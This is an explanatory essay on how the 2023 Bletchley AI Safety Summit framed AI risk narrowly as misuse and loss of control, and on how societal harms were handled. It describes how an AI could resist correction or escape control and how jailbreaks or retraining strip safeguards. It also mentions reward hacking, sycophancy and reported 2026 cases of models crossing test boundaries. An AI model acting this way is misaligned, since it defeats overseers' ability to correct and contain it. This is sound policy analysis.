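# Narrow and broad framings of AI risk in governance: catastrophic misuse and loss of control, or inequality and injustice

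## The 2023 summit and the two ways of framing AI risk

The British government hosted the AI Safety Summit, the first global summit on AI, on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre in Milton Keynes. The organisers limited attendance to around 100 people from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society. On the first day, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. According to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), Britain had called the meeting to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI.

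The UK government used "frontier AI" to mean general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, that match or exceed the most advanced of their day. In *AI Safety Summit* (2023), which set out the scope of the meeting, officials focused the summit on two kinds of risk and left bias, misinformation and mass automation mainly to other forums. One was misuse, where someone deliberately uses AI to cause harm, for example in a cyber or biological attack. The other was loss of control, where an AI system acts against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop it. The choice intensified an older argument about what governments should count as AI risk and what they should deal with first.

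### Spring 2023

Four events between March and May 2023 put human extinction on the political agenda. In mid-March OpenAI released GPT-4, a language model much more capable than the one ChatGPT had launched with a few months before. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories, who now number more than 31,000, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. They feared "loss of control of our civilization", but they also asked about propaganda and the automation of jobs. The letter's notes cite two works that readers of the later dispute might expect to find on opposite sides: *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on machines far more intelligent than people, and "On the Dangers of Stochastic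 Parrots", a paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues on the risks of ever-larger language models.

In early May, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies current AI, left Google to speak freely about the technology's dangers. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reported that he had once thought smarter-than-human machines were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He also had more immediate worries about convincing fakes, lost jobs and "bad actors".

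The Statement on AI Risk followed on 30 May. In a single sentence, its signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics, nuclear war and other society-wide risks. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, fellow neural network pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories. Leaders from Meta did not sign. According to a short preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the statement was meant to make this easier. In the press release, Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, called misinformation and malicious use immediate risks that people were already grappling with, and urged governments and the AI industry to confront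 the possible threat to human existence as well. Critics replied that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms already happening, which is now known as the distraction argument.

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, shared the statement and wrote that the government was looking at it carefully. Britain's plan to host a global summit that autumn was public by 7 June.

### The narrow and the broad framing

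Under the narrow framing, AI governance is mainly about preventing large-scale misuse and loss of control. Under the broad framing, it covers all serious harms, including discrimination, job loss, inequality and concentrated power. Many of these are societal harms, which come from the ordinary use of AI and don't require an attacker or a loss of control. The narrow framing is unrelated to "narrow AI", an engineering term for a system built for one task or a few. The two framings differ in scope and priority, but they are not opposites. The broad framing also includes catastrophe, so a person can hold it and still fear extinction.

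The term "framing" comes from the study of political communication, where the usual reference is Entman's *Framing* (1993). According to the passage reproduced in Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)*, framing an issue means selecting some aspects of reality and making them more salient to promote a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral evaluation and a remedy. In policy, the moral evaluation usually means naming a responsible party. The Statement on AI Risk only partly fits this definition. Its signatories agreed on a problem and its priority, but the statement's single sentence doesn't include a cause, a responsible party or a remedy, which probably helped so many different people to sign it.

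A general-purpose chatbot shows how much the choice of framing matters. On the narrow framing, the problem is the harm the chatbot could help someone do, or that a more capable successor might do by itself. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. On this framing, the causes are the model's capability and the people who would abuse it, and responsibility falls on the few companies able to train such models. The remedy is to test for dangerous capabilities before release, and to hold back or more closely guard any model that passes a threshold. Twelve companies published or updated plans for doing this in 2025.

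An official who takes the broad framing starts with the people affected by the same chatbot. Bengio and colleagues found no effect of AI on overall employment by late 2025, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. They also found that models do worse in languages that are scarce in their training data. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10%. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students, some of whom practised mathematics with an AI tutor that could simply give them the answers. These students did better in practice, but once they lost access they scored about 17% lower in examinations than students who had never had the tool. On the broad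 framing, such problems come from how firms and schools use the chatbot, and from whose data and interests shaped it. Responsibility extends to employers, schools and ministries, and the remedies include labour law, audits for discrimination, retraining and a right of appeal.

Both descriptions can be true of the same product, but testing its knowledge of pathogens would catch none of the harms in the classroom, and auditing it for discrimination would not stop anyone from asking about pathogens. Some framings fall between the two. Bengio and colleagues covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact in their 2025 edition and dropped them from the 2026 edition, but kept jobs and human autonomy.

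### "AI safety" and "AI ethics"

People often map the two framings onto two research communities. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) trace AI safety to Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about superintelligence as a threat to human existence, and to a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, that turned such worries into engineering tasks. One task was to prevent "reward hacking", in which a system scores well on its stated measure without doing what its designers wanted. Effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with limited resources, has strongly influenced the field. AI ethics grew out of critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science, and is mainly concerned with fairness, accountability and transparency in systems already in use. When a model goes wrong, safety researchers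 tend to look for a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers look for historical inequities that the system has absorbed and scaled up.

The two communities mostly work separately. Roytburg and Miller analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations were within one community. They also classed 51% of researchers with at least two papers as "mixed". But they sorted researchers by keywords, and a single term from the other community's list was enough to make someone mixed, so this figure surely overstates how many people work in both fields. It does suggest that the communities share vocabulary more than they collaborate.

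In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,775 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers. Topics such as racial disparity, facial recognition and people's lack of recourse against automated decisions appeared only in the ethics papers, while catastrophic risk and backdoor attacks (hidden triggers planted in a model) appeared only in the safety papers. Both groups worked on explaining how models reach their outputs, on unreliable benchmarks and, increasingly, on malicious use. A language model scored the papers for how far they engaged with the other field, and 95.4% were classed as "disengagement". This mostly means that they didn't discuss the other field's concerns, often because the topic gave no reason to, as with a paper on biased loan decisions that doesn't mention superintelligence. Researchers tried to discredit the other field's position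 in only 32 papers.

The labels also mislead in a more basic way, because most published AI safety research is not about extinction. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), an earlier review, covered 383 papers, mostly peer-reviewed, collected by November 2023. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, where models fail because their input is messy or unusual. The review left out the online forums that host much of the discussion of existential risk and included only some of the work posted without peer review, so it represents journals and conferences better than the movement as a whole.

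The word "safety" is also used for different sets of risks. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that the field should include any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, which would cover work on bias, privacy and misinformation. The British government used nearly the same definition in 2023, with psychological and economic harms included, but then chose a much smaller agenda for the summit. Some writers on existential risk have preferred to use more terms. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) treats safety, ethics and "existential safety" as three separate subjects, so a self-driving car that might kill a passenger raises a safety issue but not an existential one.

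### Four distinctions that the dispute merges

Much of the debate uses the terms "near-term" and "long-term", which cause confusion. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, give the example of Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who argued against Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument does not depend on superhuman AI coming soon. The two sides actually disagreed about whether work on the problem today is important and feasible, but the focus on dates obscured this. Prunkl and Whittlestone split the near/long-term contrast into four dimensions: how advanced the AI is, when its effects arrive, how certain they are and how extreme they are.

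For a government choosing priorities it helps to cut "extreme" more finely, and to ask four things about any harm:

- Is it near or far in time?
- Has anyone already observed it?
- Can people reverse it?
- Does it fall on particular groups or on everyone?

Present harms from AI are usually described as near, observed, reversible and confined to certain groups, and catastrophes as distant, unobserved, irreversible and universal. Kamala Harris, then US vice president, challenged this division in a speech in London on the summit's first day. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* recounts that she asked whether it was not "existential for him" when an older person loses a healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm. Her example does not meet the strict definition of existential risk, which is human extinction or a permanent collapse or loss of control, but it does show that a harm to one person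 can be irreversible. The contrasts in timing, evidence and who is affected also have exceptions.

| Distinctions | An example that separates them |
|---|---|
| Time and observation | A novice builds a biological weapon with a chatbot already on the market. The danger is near, but the concern rests on tests and not on a known attack. |
| Time and reversibility | Today's decision-making software entrenches an inequality that later generations cannot undo, a possibility that Prunkl and Whittlestone raise. |
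| Time and who bears the harm | Convincing fakes are here now, and they make it harder for everyone to know what is true. |
| Observation and reversibility | People already use AI to make intimate images of others without consent. Victims cannot call back every copy. |
| Observation and who bears the harm | Mass automation of office work has not happened. If it does, it will hit some occupations long before others. |
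| Reversibility and who bears the harm | A patient wrongly loses medical cover and never recovers. The harm is permanent and falls on one person. |

A risk can also move from hypothetical to partly observed. Bengio and colleagues, working from evidence published before December 2025, judged that AI systems still lacked the capabilities for a loss of control. By November 2026, the World Internet Conference could cite cases in which models had crossed the boundaries of their test environments and affected real systems. In one case at OpenAI, a model got around its controls, and in others at Anthropic, engineers had misconfigured the test environment. None of these incidents amounts to a permanent loss of control, but it is no longer accurate to treat the whole subject as hypothetical.

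The World Internet Conference proposes ranking risks by urgency and potential consequences. Urgency depends on whether harm is already occurring, how fast it spreads and how long people have to intervene. Potential consequences depend on reach, duration and reversibility. This is an improvement on "near" and "long" term, though the urgency scale still combines whether harm has been observed with timing. Both scales rely on qualitative judgments without numerical thresholds, so two ministries could apply them to the same chatbot and set different priorities.

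## How the summit's agenda was drawn

The British government began 2023 with a broad view of AI risk. On 29 March, a week after the Future of Life Institute's open letter, it presented its policy plans to Parliament in a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). The paper lists the values that AI might threaten: safety, security, fairness, privacy and agency, human rights, societal well-being and prosperity. It illustrates the risks with six hypothetical cases, including one in which a lender's software offers people different terms because of their race or gender. Others involve pornographic deepfakes, disinformation that weakens trust in democratic institutions, and hackers who need little technical skill. Existing regulators would deal with such risks by applying five principles, including fairness and the ability to contest a decision, and the government planned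 no new law at first.

Catastrophic risks were a small part of this plan. The government wanted a central team to monitor AI risks across the economy, including "high impact but low probability" ones. Its examples of these were AI biosecurity risks and existential risks from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people at most intellectual tasks. Seven months later, the summit focused mainly on risks closely related to these two.

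The white paper also excluded from its scope sustainability, access to data and computing power, and the balance of rights between AI developers and content producers. None of the six cases involved someone losing a job. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, acknowledged in her foreword that some people feared AI would replace or displace jobs, but wrote that the government envisaged AI that complements people's work.

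### From "including" to "focus"

When Rishi Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, its subject was still "the risks of AI, including frontier systems". The UK government's announcement, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, also mentioned the previous week's Statement on AI Risk. The government's event page, *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), has the slightly narrower wording "the risks of AI, especially at the frontier of development". On 4 September the government announced a focus on risks "created or significantly exacerbated by the most powerful AI systems", such as easier access to information that could undermine biosecurity.

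This wording could still cover broader harms, since a powerful chatbot can worsen disinformation or job loss as well as increase the danger of a biological attack. The government published five objectives with it: a shared understanding of frontier risks, a process for international collaboration, safety measures for individual organisations, joint research, and a showcase of AI used for good. But none of them mentioned bias, employment or inequality.

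### The scope document

UK officials set the summit's scope in the document that introduced it. They began with a broad definition of AI safety as preventing and mitigating harms from AI. These harms could be physical, psychological or economic, whether deliberate or accidental, and could affect anyone from a single person to the whole world. By this definition, a wrongly refused loan is a safety problem. Officials then narrowed the scope by choosing which systems and which harms to discuss.

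A diagram used to set the summit's agenda sorted AI systems by capability and generality. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the summit, comes with a text description of it. In the diagram, "foundation models" are models that are trained on broad data and that developers can adapt to many tasks.

| | Narrow systems | General-purpose systems |
|---|---|---|
| In scope | Narrow AI with dangerous capabilities, such as models for bioengineering | Frontier AI, such as the most advanced language models |
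| Out of scope | Low-risk narrow systems | Foundation models below the frontier |

The white paper had taken the opposite approach. It proposed regulating the uses of AI rather than the technology, because the same chatbot poses very different risks when it summarises an article and when it gives medical advice. The diagram starts from the technology, and it has no obvious place for a simple system that does serious harm in ordinary use. The faulty algorithm in Kamala Harris's example was not "low risk" for the older person who lost a healthcare plan because of it. But it has little in common with a model for bioengineering, and a meeting about frontier AI was unlikely to discuss it.

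The choice of harms kept discrimination and job loss off the agenda. The diagram alone would not have excluded them, because its scope includes a frontier chatbot whatever harm it does. Officials reasoned that a small set of potential harms was most likely to arise at the frontier, and chose misuse and loss of control as the summit's two areas of focus. They counted biological attacks, cyberattacks, the development of dangerous technologies and interference with critical systems as misuse.

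The scope document further narrowed misuse to that by "non-state actors", a phrase that appears again in a late October press release from the UK government, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. The term covers terrorists and criminal gangs but excludes governments that use AI to watch their own citizens or spread propaganda abroad. The scope document doesn't explain this restriction, which probably made it easier for governments that distrust each other to attend.

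The passage that caused most of the later argument comes just after the two risk categories. Officials wrote that they did not mean "to minimise the wider societal risks", and named misinformation, bias and discrimination, and the potential for mass automation. They considered these "best addressed by the existing international processes" and by each country at home. Abroad, they pointed to work at the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, and at home to the white paper and other work across government. They wrote that the summit should complement these efforts, not duplicate them. This division-of-labour argument holds that a summit may set societal harms aside because other bodies are handling them. Its strength depends on whether those bodies dealt with those harms. The reference to the white paper looks weak for mass automation, since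 the white paper's illustrative risks did not include job loss.

The passage on societal risks was already in an earlier version, the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which lists an online question session on 2 October as a future event. When officials updated the document on 31 October, the day before the summit, they added a note about extra consultation events and left the passage unchanged.

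### October brings some subjects back

By then the agenda had widened a little. On 16 October the UK government published the programme for the first day, which included a roundtable on integrating frontier AI into society. Its topics were election disruption, bias, crime and online safety, and worsening global inequalities. The programme now covered some of the harms that the scope document had assigned to other forums, provided that frontier AI was the cause. The late October press release dropped inequality from the list, and the description published on the day of the roundtable restored it but dropped bias.

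Officials also heard about societal harms at the 24 public events they organised before the summit. In its summary of these events, the UK government reported that participants broadly agreed with the frontier risks on the agenda but added others, including deepfakes, financial crime, discrimination, autonomous weapons and the effect on jobs. Participants pointed out that many of these did not depend on frontier AI. The government warned that the summary was not a record of majority opinion and that some points came from a single participant, so it does not show how many people wanted a different agenda. The government promised that its new AI Safety Institute would examine social harms such as bias and disinformation as well as cyber and biological risks, but the summit itself would still deal mainly with frontier AI.

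The discussion paper, published a week before the summit, was much broader than the agenda it was meant to inform. The UK government divided the risks of frontier AI into societal harms, misuse and loss of control, and discussed societal harms first. The paper has sections on a degraded information environment, disruption to labour markets, and bias. The section on bias explains that deleting race and gender from the training data generally fails to remove discrimination because a model can infer both from names, locations and other details. Officials also thought that the concentration of market power among a few developers could make other risks worse, leave people with less say over their personal data, and erode democratic norms.

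Two passages in the government's paper blur the division between the summit's subjects and other concerns about AI. Officials wrote that discrimination by a biased model "can be seen as a kind of alignment problem", because the system is behaving in ways its developers did not intend. Alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human intentions, is the usual technical answer to loss of control. The section on loss of control, written before the delegates arrived, acknowledged that many experts considered such an outcome very unlikely and that some thought the focus on it distracted from present harms.

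Eight experts from different sides of the debate commented on a draft. Yoshua Bengio had signed the Statement on AI Risk, and Paul Christiano was a leading alignment researcher. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, was known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, and Irene Solaiman had worked on the social impact of language models. The other four were Sara Hooker, William Isaac, Alexander Babuta and John McDermid. This mix of reviewers may help explain the paper's range, but it is not evidence that they approved of the summit's agenda. The government noted that the reviewers "only provided comments for consideration" and that the paper represented neither their views nor official policy.

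### The eight roundtables

On 1 November the delegates split into eight roundtables, four on the risks of frontier AI and four on what different groups should do about them. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a policy paper subtitled "Roundtable Chairs' Summaries, 1 November", contains a short account of each roundtable, which officials had discussed with its chair.

| Roundtable | Chair | Societal harms in the summary |
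|---|---|---|
| 1. Misuse | François-Philippe Champagne, Canadian minister | None |
| 2. Unpredictable advances in capability | Yi Zeng, Chinese Academy of Sciences | None |
| 3. Loss of control | Josephine Teo, Singaporean minister | Overreliance on AI, as a route to loss of control |
| 4. Integration into society | Marietje Schaake, Stanford Cyber Policy Institute | The main subject |
| 5. What developers should do | Michelle Donelan, British minister | None |
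| 6. What national policymakers should do | Rebecca Finlay, Partnership on AI | "Wider societal harms" and the digital divide |
| 7. What the international community should do | Tino Cuéllar, Carnegie Endowment | Global inequalities |
| 8. What scientists should do | Angela McLean, British government's chief scientific adviser | Concentrated power, and the inclusion of more regions and languages |

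Only one of the four discussions of risk was about society, but delegates returned to the subject when they discussed remedies. Finlay's group listed misuse, loss of control and wider societal harms as risks that governments should address. Cuéllar's group proposed three priorities for international collaboration over the next twelve months, including sharing the benefits of AI in ways that narrow global inequalities.

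Participants in the fourth roundtable concluded that the societal risks of known frontier AI "are an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". Teo's group, by contrast, concluded that current models do not present an existential risk, though it could not rule one out for future models. Societal risks are therefore the only present danger that the summaries describe as existential.

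Teo's group used the word to mean a threat to humanity, while Schaake's group meant a threat to the survival of certain institutions and rights. Damage to democracy would meet the strict definition of existential risk only if it were global and permanent, and the summary includes no argument that it would be. The remedies in the summary are fairly modest. The participants wanted governments to clarify how existing rules on privacy, liability and intellectual property apply to AI, and to use public procurement to show how they would evaluate the technology. They called for continuous evaluations that measure effects on society and consider how people use a model in the real world. They also wanted a wide cross-section of citizens, including young people, to sit on government advisory boards.

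### The declaration and the chair's summary

The governments at Bletchley Park acknowledged both kinds of risk in their joint declaration, which addresses everyday harms first. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they noted that organisations already use AI in housing, employment, education, health and justice, and that it poses significant risks there. They listed human rights, fairness, accountability, bias mitigation and privacy among the matters that need attention. They called all of these "critically important" and affirmed "the necessity and urgency of addressing them".

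The signatories turned to frontier AI in the next paragraph. They saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They called it "especially urgent" to better understand these risks and how to address them. They did not mention extinction or say how large a harm must be to count as catastrophic.

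The signatories used similar language for both kinds of risk, "urgency" for everyday harms and "especially urgent" for frontier AI, but their commitments differed more. They welcomed the work of existing forums on everyday harms. For the specific risks of frontier AI, they resolved to "intensify and sustain" their cooperation, including at future summits, and to support an international network of scientific research. They also set an agenda to build a shared scientific understanding of AI safety risks and to develop national policies in response, with more transparency from companies, evaluation metrics, tools for safety testing, and scientific expertise inside government.

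Britain, as chair, then published a statement on the whole summit. It said participants recognised that misuse, loss of control and possible leaps in capability were "particularly pressing". It also reported "suggestions" that societal risks "may themselves pose an urgent threat to democracy, human rights, and equality". Schaake's group had put this much more firmly the day before. The chair reported the group's conclusion as a suggestion, and changed "are" to "may" and "existential" to "urgent".

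Other parts of the statement are more favourable to the broad framing. The chair reported that participants disagreed about which risks should come first but thought it possible to address both frontier risks and existing harms. Participants on both days wanted governments to tackle current harms with "the same energy, cross-disciplinary expertise, and urgency" as frontier risks. They discussed biased training data, the position of women and minority groups, and developing countries that will be affected by AI but lack the means to build it.

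The practical results were less balanced. Governments backed a scientific report, led by Bengio, on frontier AI. Ten countries and the European Union also agreed with leading developers on a plan for testing new models, as set out in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, whose remit included bias and misinformation. The main new commitment on inequality was an £80 million programme to support responsible AI in Africa, funded by Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and others. The chair also listed more ambitious topics for later meetings. The first six of the eight were mostly about testing, safety standards and open-source models, while the seventh was election interference and the last was equity.

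The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, a group of British MPs, had drawn up its own list of twelve AI governance challenges that summer. In *Bletchley Park AI summit SITC Chair comment* (2023), its chair, Greg Clark, congratulated the government on a successful summit and agreed that the declaration identified real risks. But he noted that existential risk from frontier AI was only one of the twelve challenges, and he asked ministers to treat "here-and-now issues" as a priority, including bias, faked speech and the exposure of personal data.

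### Exclusions, cuts and changes of wording

The summit gave some attention to societal harms, though critics sometimes describe it as having ignored them. The clearest exclusion was by type of technology, since ordinary narrow AI and older general-purpose models had no roundtable. These include much of the software already used in 2023 to help decide on loans, benefits and job applications. The declaration's signatories acknowledged the risks in such areas but left them to other forums.

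Job loss also almost disappeared from the agenda. It had its own section in the discussion paper, and people raised it at the events before the summit, but none of the eight roundtable summaries mentions it, and the chair's statement refers only to "newly created" jobs for which people will need skills. Misuse by governments received little more attention. The declaration's reference to "intentional misuse" was not limited to non-state actors, but the chair recorded that military use was not the main subject on either day.

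Bias, election disruption, online safety and global inequality stayed on the agenda but got less time. Delegates could discuss them as effects of frontier AI at one of the four roundtables on risk, and some returned to them in the afternoon's more general discussions.

The change in how the summit's documents treated false information was partly a change in wording. The scope document assigned misinformation to other forums. The discussion paper classed falsehoods that a model produces or people spread by accident as societal harms, and deliberate disinformation as misuse. A fake video of a candidate could therefore count as either, depending on why someone shared it. The declaration's signatories then named disinformation among the risks that frontier AI may amplify.

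## What misuse and loss of control cover

Whether a use of AI, such as making a fake video, counts as misuse depends on intent. The UK government's scope document builds its list of misuse risks around a "bad actor" who uses new AI capabilities. The AI itself may work exactly as its developers designed it, as Grey and Segerie (2025) point out in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a survey of risks from everyday harms to extinction.

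Officials defined loss of control less clearly. They wrote only of risks from advanced AI that people would want to be "aligned with our values and intentions", without saying what could go wrong. In the Bletchley Declaration, the UK government and the other signatories referred to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The definition that best fits both texts is that an AI system acts against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop it. The second condition is needed because almost any software fault would meet the first.

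Neither definition includes a minimum amount of harm. In *What does the future of AI look like?*, Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit, called misuse and loss of control the areas of "biggest potential risk for the global community". But a student who uses a chatbot to help break into a school's computers is also misusing AI. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects about 10% of the world's population and humanity can eventually recover, while statutes set their own thresholds.

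### How misuse leads to harm

Misuse starts with someone who wants to do harm but lacks the skill, time or help. According to the UK government, delegates at François-Philippe Champagne's roundtable concluded that GPT-4 and its equivalents made attacks "slightly easier" for less sophisticated actors. AI can also help skilled attackers. In its discussion paper, the UK government reported that AI had helped create computer viruses that change over time to avoid detection, work that would previously have taken experts much longer.

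The model must then add something to what the person could already do. Researchers call this difference "uplift" and often measure it against a search engine. If a web search finds the same instructions, the model has made little difference. In 2023 officials admitted that studies of biological and chemical risks did not yet control for this, so it was unclear whether frontier AI added anything. CSIS noted that RAND, an American research institute, was then running a study that made the comparison. The concern had grown by 2025, when several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices make weapons, according to Bengio and colleagues.

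Catastrophic misuse also requires safeguards to fail. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users have repeatedly found ways around the refusals. When a developer publishes a model openly, others can cheaply retrain it to remove its safety features, and, as Yi Zeng's group observed at the summit, nobody can withdraw the model afterwards. Other safeguards don't involve AI. A supplier can refuse to sell a dangerous material, and a hospital can repair a flaw in its software before anyone exploits it.

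Finally, the attack has to work. In 2023 officials still saw significant barriers to novel laboratory work, and they did not know whether AI would help cyberattackers more than defenders. A model can therefore give a dangerous answer that leads to no harm, so tests of models are an imperfect guide to how many attacks will succeed.

### How loss of control leads to harm

Loss of control usually begins when an AI system learns a goal that nobody intended. Developers cannot fully express a complex aim such as "be helpful" in code, so they train a model to score highly on measures derived from people's preferences, and it learns the aim only approximately. Officials cited recommendation algorithms that increase consumption of extremist content as an existing example of misaligned AI, although presumably no engineer intended this.

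The worry is that a system that consistently pursues an unintended goal, even one that is not hostile, may act to avoid correction, because many goals are easier to reach without human interference. Misuse can also cause loss of control when a person gives a system a dangerous goal, such as preserving itself.

The system also needs enough autonomy to act on its goal. An agent has much more autonomy than a chatbot that only answers questions, because the agent's software lets the model plan and take many actions without a person approving each one. Officials wrote in 2023 that agents struggled with most tasks and often got stuck in loops. They were watching for three abilities that could help an agent escape control: manipulating people, breaking into computers, and copying itself and adapting on other machines.

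People may fail to correct an AI system because they don't notice what it is doing, or notice too late to stop it. They may also depend on it so heavily that switching it off would be too disruptive. In that case, they could gradually lose influence even if the system never resisted. Officials argued that any of these failures would be catastrophic only if AI had some control over systems with large effects, such as military or financial ones.

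Researchers have many laboratory examples of AI systems pursuing unintended goals, so the main disagreement is about how capable such systems will become and how easily people could correct them. Some sceptics doubt that anyone will build systems able to defeat human countermeasures, and others think that general-purpose agents would be easy to control. Some researchers, by contrast, regard loss of control as the default result of current AI development. In 2023 this argument was almost entirely about future systems.

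### Cases at the border

Five kinds of harm show where the summit's two categories stop.

| Case | Misuse as the summit defined it? | Loss of control as the summit defined it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud committed with AI | In part | No |
| Sexual deepfakes | Mostly not | No |
| State surveillance | No | No |
| A chatbot that encourages self-harm | No | No, except on a very literal reading |
| The 2026 strike on a school in Minab | No | Probably not |

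Fraud involves every step of misuse, but the organisers put it in two places. In the discussion paper, they treated cloned voices and persuasive scam messages as a cyber risk, since most cyberattackers get into an organisation by tricking someone. At the summit, they assigned crime and online safety to Marietje Schaake's roundtable on society. The scope document's list covers a forged email that gives an attacker access to a company's network, but it doesn't obviously cover a cloned voice that persuades a pensioner to hand over their savings.

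Sexual deepfakes are also made deliberately, mostly by private individuals. But the scope document does not list them, and many are made with types of AI that the summit did not cover. Officials classed the image generator DALL·E 3 as narrow AI and left it out of the discussion paper. A general-purpose chatbot is within the summit's scope, even if it makes the same picture as a narrow image generator and the harm to the victim is the same.

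The summit focused on non-state actors, so its account of misuse left out state surveillance, however severe the harm. Grey and Segerie, by contrast, count nation states among those who can misuse AI. One of their examples of a potentially catastrophic harm is surveillance that helps an authoritarian government control hundreds of millions of people.

CSIS saw the same gap in cybersecurity. Much of the debate in Washington was about Chinese espionage, while the discussion at Bletchley Park seemed to cover only non-state threats. Restricting the discussion to non-state threats did leave delegates with a goal they could plausibly agree on, keeping biological weapons from terrorists, because nearly every country represented was a party to the treaty that bans those weapons.

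When a chatbot encourages someone to harm themselves, the case is closer to loss of control than to misuse, because usually nobody intended the model to behave that way. One possible cause is sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with whatever a user believes. The case also differs from loss of control, because the chatbot needs no autonomy to do this harm and its developer can retrain it or take it offline. Officials placed dangerous advice, and models that nudge people towards harmful actions, under societal harms. The declaration's phrase "alignment with human intent" is broad enough to include such a chatbot, though the context suggests that the signatories had larger failures in mind.

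The strike in Minab is harder to classify because the facts are in dispute. It killed about 120 children at a school during the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that Maven, an AI-enabled military system made by Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours of the war. Press reports citing US officials attribute the school strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. In Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), Palantir said there was no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026), Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes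 the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played.

On any of these accounts, the strike was not misuse as the summit defined it. A state carried it out, and none of the accounts suggests that anyone meant to hit a school. There is also no sign that an AI system pursued its own goal and resisted correction. If outdated intelligence fully explains the strike, the same mistake could have happened without AI. If officers approved targets because they trusted the software too much, the strike resembles the overreliance that Josephine Teo's group discussed as a route to loss of control. Even then, people had kept the authority to stop the strike but did not use it well.

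### How much is still speculative

Teo's group judged in November 2023 that AI systems were "relatively easily controlled" because they needed a person to prompt them, generally failed when asked to plan over time towards a goal, and could do little in the real world. The group expected future models to improve on all three. It was unsure whether anyone could ever develop systems that would substantially evade human control, but it found "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future models.

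That is a weak claim, since people can rarely rule out anything about a technology that does not exist yet. The group still thought it might be right to act soon, possibly by pausing some aspects of frontier development.

Nobody has observed a catastrophe caused by AI, so it is still fair to call one speculative. But several events in 2026 provide evidence about the earlier steps that could lead to one, so it is no longer fair to call those steps speculative. Each event is evidence about only some of the steps.

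The clearest new evidence on misuse concerns the capability that AI can add. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures designed to withstand quantum computers. Digital signatures prove who sent a message or issued a piece of software. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The model found the attack in 60 hours, with about $100,000 in usage costs, and it effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Cryptographers usually measure this strength in bits, and each bit doubles an attacker's work, so halving the number of bits cuts that work by far more than half. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

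The experts reviewing HAWK had not found this attack, so a search engine could not have supplied it. The old doubt about whether AI adds anything to a web search therefore no longer applies to this kind of work. But no bad actor was involved, no safeguard failed, and nobody had deployed HAWK, so the discovery probably prevented harm. It is also weak evidence about biological weapons, because an attacker would need materials and laboratory skill as well as knowledge.

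In August, OpenAI said that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its upcoming model Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. This does not mean that OpenAI found such capabilities, but it is a much more serious concern than the "slightly easier" of 2023.

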